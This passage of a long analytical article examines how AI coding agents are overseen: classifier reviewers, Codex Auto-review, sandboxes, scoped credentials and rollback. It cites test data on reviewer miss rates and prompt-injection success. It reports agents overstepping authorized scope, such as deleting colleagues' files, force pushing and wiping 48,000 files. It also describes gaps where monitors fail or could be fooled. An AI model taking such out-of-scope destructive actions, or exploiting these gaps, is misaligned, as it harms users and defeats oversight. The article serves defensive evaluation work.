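The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this because a tool that blocked one harmless action in 12 would be hard to use. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for overeager actions like those in the sample could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

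In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, or one earlier approval as permission for similar actions.

A low false-block rate can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. If two in every 10,000 actions are harmful, then at the March rates the classifier would block one or two of those and about 40 harmless ones. False blocks alone could explain a figure from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

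### Codex and Kiro

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Codex, a second agent reviews only the main agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven. The main agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so users faced three questions instead of 720.

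This reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it sees tool output and can run read-only checks, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can therefore find out who owns a file, but it also reads material an attacker may have written. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

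Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. Their own testers misled it in some cases. They also say it can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, partly because it doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox.

Kiro applies the user's rules first and sends only the remaining actions to its reviewer. Giri and Raina report that during a sample week inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions. The reviewer handled roughly 97% of the rest without the user, passed about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. These figures show that Kiro rarely interrupts users, but Giri and Raina don't report what share of harmful actions the reviewer caught, so it's unclear how well Kiro protects them.

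### The evidence behind the August default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it relied partly on the experiment in which paid testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also published evidence from real sessions and from simulated attacks.

#### Flagged sessions

The real sessions came from May and June, and from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged for how much harm each one contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

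The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for dangerous work, as Chad Kunsman at Gusto does for production infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The percentages also leave out how often Anthropic flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Based on the published percentages, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful. Auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of serious harm despite its lower published percentage. Anthropic also didn't publish a figure for bypass mode, which would have been more useful to someone considering giving up full autonomy.

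#### Simulated attacks

Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether a repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

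Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
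| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of mode. Claude models with no reviewer resisted more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one, although auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode. So few attacks succeeded against the Claude models that the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds. If Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of the three, the 0.09% success rate is about two successes in 2,160.

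The absence of successful attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, not 720 different attacks. By the rule of three, 720 independent failures would put the attack success rate below about 0.4%, but 72 would only put it below about 4%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

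Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop every kind of prompt injection. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, although the August data cover only Claude Code.

### When nobody has stated the limit

Automatic reviewers do much worse when an action looks ordinary but breaks a rule they don't know. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task, but the request often omitted part of that limit. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying that it could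 delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved.

The three reviewers allowed between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized ones. There was no statistically significant evidence that they could tell the two kinds apart. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned.

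Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limit, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to both Alex and the `auth` component. They asked the reviewers to judge the same actions again, with and without this sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed in the original run | Judged again, same request | Judged again, limit stated |
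|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% of 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 80% | 20% |

Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, so the rows can't be used to rank the products. Stating the limit also reduced false blocks, from 10–42% to 2% or 3%. Claude Code's first two figures differ even though the actions and the request were the same, which shows that a reviewer's decisions can vary for no apparent reason.

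Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of this information. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of the 84 actions with a stronger model and 77 with its usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one when Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the actions, but only because that model refused to answer the second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Switching to Opus 5.5 also raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on 224 authorized actions from other tasks.

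Showing reviewers the output of the agent's tools didn't reduce misses overall either, unless they were also told the limit. When the same test was run on several models, stating the limit cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool output cut them further to 2%. For example, a reviewer needs both the rule that only Alex's files are allowed and a way to tell which files are Alex's.

The agents also behaved better. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the statement of what the user had authorized, and Claude Code's rate of overstepping rose from 0% to 17.1%.

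#### Why the catch rates differ so much

A reviewer can block 89% of dangerous commands in one test and allow most out-of-scope actions in another without being inconsistent. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's old file looks the same as deleting one's own. The 52 overeager actions from March fall between these cases because the classifier usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the action was permitted.

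Codex's reviewer has the same problem. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, apparently because it predicted little harm. That may be reasonable for a scratch file, but a colleague might disagree if the action affected their experiment.

Yang and colleagues used a benchmark designed to leave limits unclear, so agents on ordinary projects probably overstep less often. The sentences they added came from the answer key and were complete, but a busy developer's instructions rarely are. The study also didn't test human reviewers. A developer may know that the files belong to a colleague but might not recognise them from a string of numbers in a prompt.

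Still, writing the limit down takes little effort. Anthropic says auto mode treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, even when its default rules would allow them. But Claude Code may drop the instruction when it shortens a long conversation, so a limit that must always hold belongs in a deny rule.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Willison prefers a sandbox to a model that can make mistakes. In March 2026 he wrote that he still wanted one that restricts files and network connections "in a deterministic way", meaning that it always allows or always blocks a given action. In August he resolved to look for productive ways to run agents without giving them access to anything that could cause harm.

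A sandbox is most useful when neither the agent nor its reviewer understands what a command will do. In the case of the 48,000 deleted files, a sandbox with no write access to the live project would have stopped the cleanup script without anyone having to foresee the deletion.

#### How much the boundary covers

Anthropic describes several kinds of isolation for Claude Code.

| Boundary | What it confines | What remains exposed |
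|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Anything the agent's file tools, hooks and connected tool servers can reach |
| Container | The whole agent | Writable folders, plus any credentials and network access inside |
| Virtual machine | The whole agent, with a separate operating system kernel | The same, but with stronger separation from the developer's computer |
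| Anthropic's cloud session | The whole agent, on a virtual machine that Anthropic runs | The project's code and the sites on an allowed list |

By default, commands in the built-in sandbox could write only inside the project but could read almost everything on the computer, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. That included files that might hold passwords, so the limit on network connections was essential. Allowing connections to a large site such as GitHub could still let data leak.

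A sandbox is also easy to lose without noticing. If Claude Code's built-in sandbox couldn't start, for example because a component was missing, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands without it. Companies that depend on the sandbox need the setting that stops commands from running without it.

#### What strict limits cost

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability must be configured. It wrote this while introducing auto mode, but others describe similar drawbacks. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox for Linux, notes that containers and small virtual machines require developers to maintain system images and add a noticeable delay when an agent runs many short commands. Some tools, including Docker, don't work inside Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

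Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how restrictions affect agents' work. They tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 command-line tasks under three sets of rules. The first gave the agent administrator rights and free access to files and the network. The second removed the administrator rights. The third also made most of the file system read-only and limited network access to 205 domains and the model provider's service.

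Under the strictest rules, every combination's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 points. File and network limits and tighter privilege controls added only 1.8, so a developer whose agent already works without administrator rights may lose much less than the headline figures suggest.

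The losses were also fairly predictable. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the strictest rules, the success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could run its usual build and test commands inside a planned sandbox to see which jobs its restrictions would hinder.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when something failed. In the two tasks examined more closely, almost all the extra cost came from agents replacing what they couldn't get, for instance by building tools from source code. Telling them the limits at the start might have saved some of this work, though the study didn't test that. Davidovich and colleagues measured the cost of the restrictions, but not how much security the restrictions provide. The researchers work for Accomplish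 AI, which funded the study.

#### Access control instead of approval

Fisher, an engineer at Granola, which makes an AI note-taking app, argues in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that access control should replace approval prompts altogether. He points out that companies don't read every script an employee runs. They give the employee accounts with limited rights, and the services enforce those limits without relying on a person who can get tired. He thinks agents should get their own credentials on the same terms. In his view, an engineer who insists on prompts has in effect admitted that the computer holds credentials the agent shouldn't use, and will sooner or later approve the wrong request.

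The argument is convincing about credentials, as the overpowered token at PocketOS showed. But turning off prompts doesn't limit what a token can do. Fisher says bypass mode "forces" developers to set up proper permissions, yet a developer can turn it on in seconds on a laptop full of powerful credentials. His title therefore makes sense only for people who limit access first.

Credentials also protect only the resources that require them. The agent that deleted 48,000 files needed no password, because the files were on the developer's own disk. Some services don't offer narrowly scoped credentials, as Crane said of Railway.

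Narrow credentials can be very effective where they exist. To let Claude Code deploy test applications to the hosting service Fly.io, Willison created a separate organization there, set a $5 budget and gave the agent a key that worked only inside that organization. The agent could then deploy freely with very little money at risk.

Products can help by keeping credentials away from the agent. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the main GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a more limited credential for the repository. Gemini CLI removes passwords and access tokens from the environment before running each command, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of 11 coding agents.

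#### Undoing mistakes

Rollback lets an agent work freely as long as its mistakes are reversible. *Harness Engineering* found that OpenCode, a coding agent with no sandbox, instead saves checkpoints of the project in a hidden Git repository. Auto mode also relies on version control when it allows edits inside the project without review. But Git can restore only committed work. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before commands such as `git reset --hard` and shows the classifier what it finds.

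The ability to roll back changes is a good reason to let an agent make edits without asking, but not to let it send messages, make payments or access private data without asking.

#### Locks that developers can't remove

Any of these protections fails if a frustrated developer turns it off, so OpenAI sets central requirements for its own employees. They must run Codex either in read-only mode or in a mode that can write only to approved folders, and they cannot switch to full access. They can reach expected websites freely but need approval for unfamiliar ones.

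In Claude Code, administrators can enforce the built-in sandbox or remove auto mode from the menu. They can't set the program to run only in a container, so using a team's shared container is voluntary unless the company also controls what developers install on their computers. Central controls are most valuable where one person's shortcut could harm many others, such as on a production network. They may just create more work on a disposable machine.

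### What is left for a track record to decide

Automatic review is so cheap that an agent's record will rarely justify removing it. Suppose each check costs one cent, including delays and false blocks, and catches 83% of harmful actions. Under the simple model of when review is worth its cost, an agent would need about 2.5 million clean actions before it made sense to drop the check on actions that risk a $10,000 loss, compared with 14,700 before dropping a human prompt. For such actions, the practical decision is when automatic review can replace a person.

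A record of the agent's work can also help users decide where to set the boundary. OpenAI advises users whose reviewer handles too many routine requests to examine past sessions, then give the agent access to a specific folder or command. This is a small version of earned autonomy, but the log shows only what access the agent needs, not whether it would use that access safely. Daily requests to deploy to production show only that deployment is part of the agent's work. Months of successful deployments to a test system would be better evidence that it can deploy safely.

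The reviewer also needs a track record, because its rules and underlying model both change and its catch rate depends on how clearly the project states its limits. A team could keep a set of harmless test commands and known mistakes from its own projects and have the reviewer check them after each update, without executing them. This would take far less time than supervising every action and would show whether the reviewer still recognises the team's limits.

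A reviewer and a sandbox still leave some decisions unsettled. If an agent's job is to change a production database, the sandbox has to let it in and the reviewer has to accept that such changes are authorized, but a particular change may still be a bad one. Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will eventually have the same permissions as employees, and joked in April that this "far future" might arrive as soon as late 2026. For access of that kind, the best reason to let an agent act alone is still a record of similar work, checked by people who knew what the result should be.
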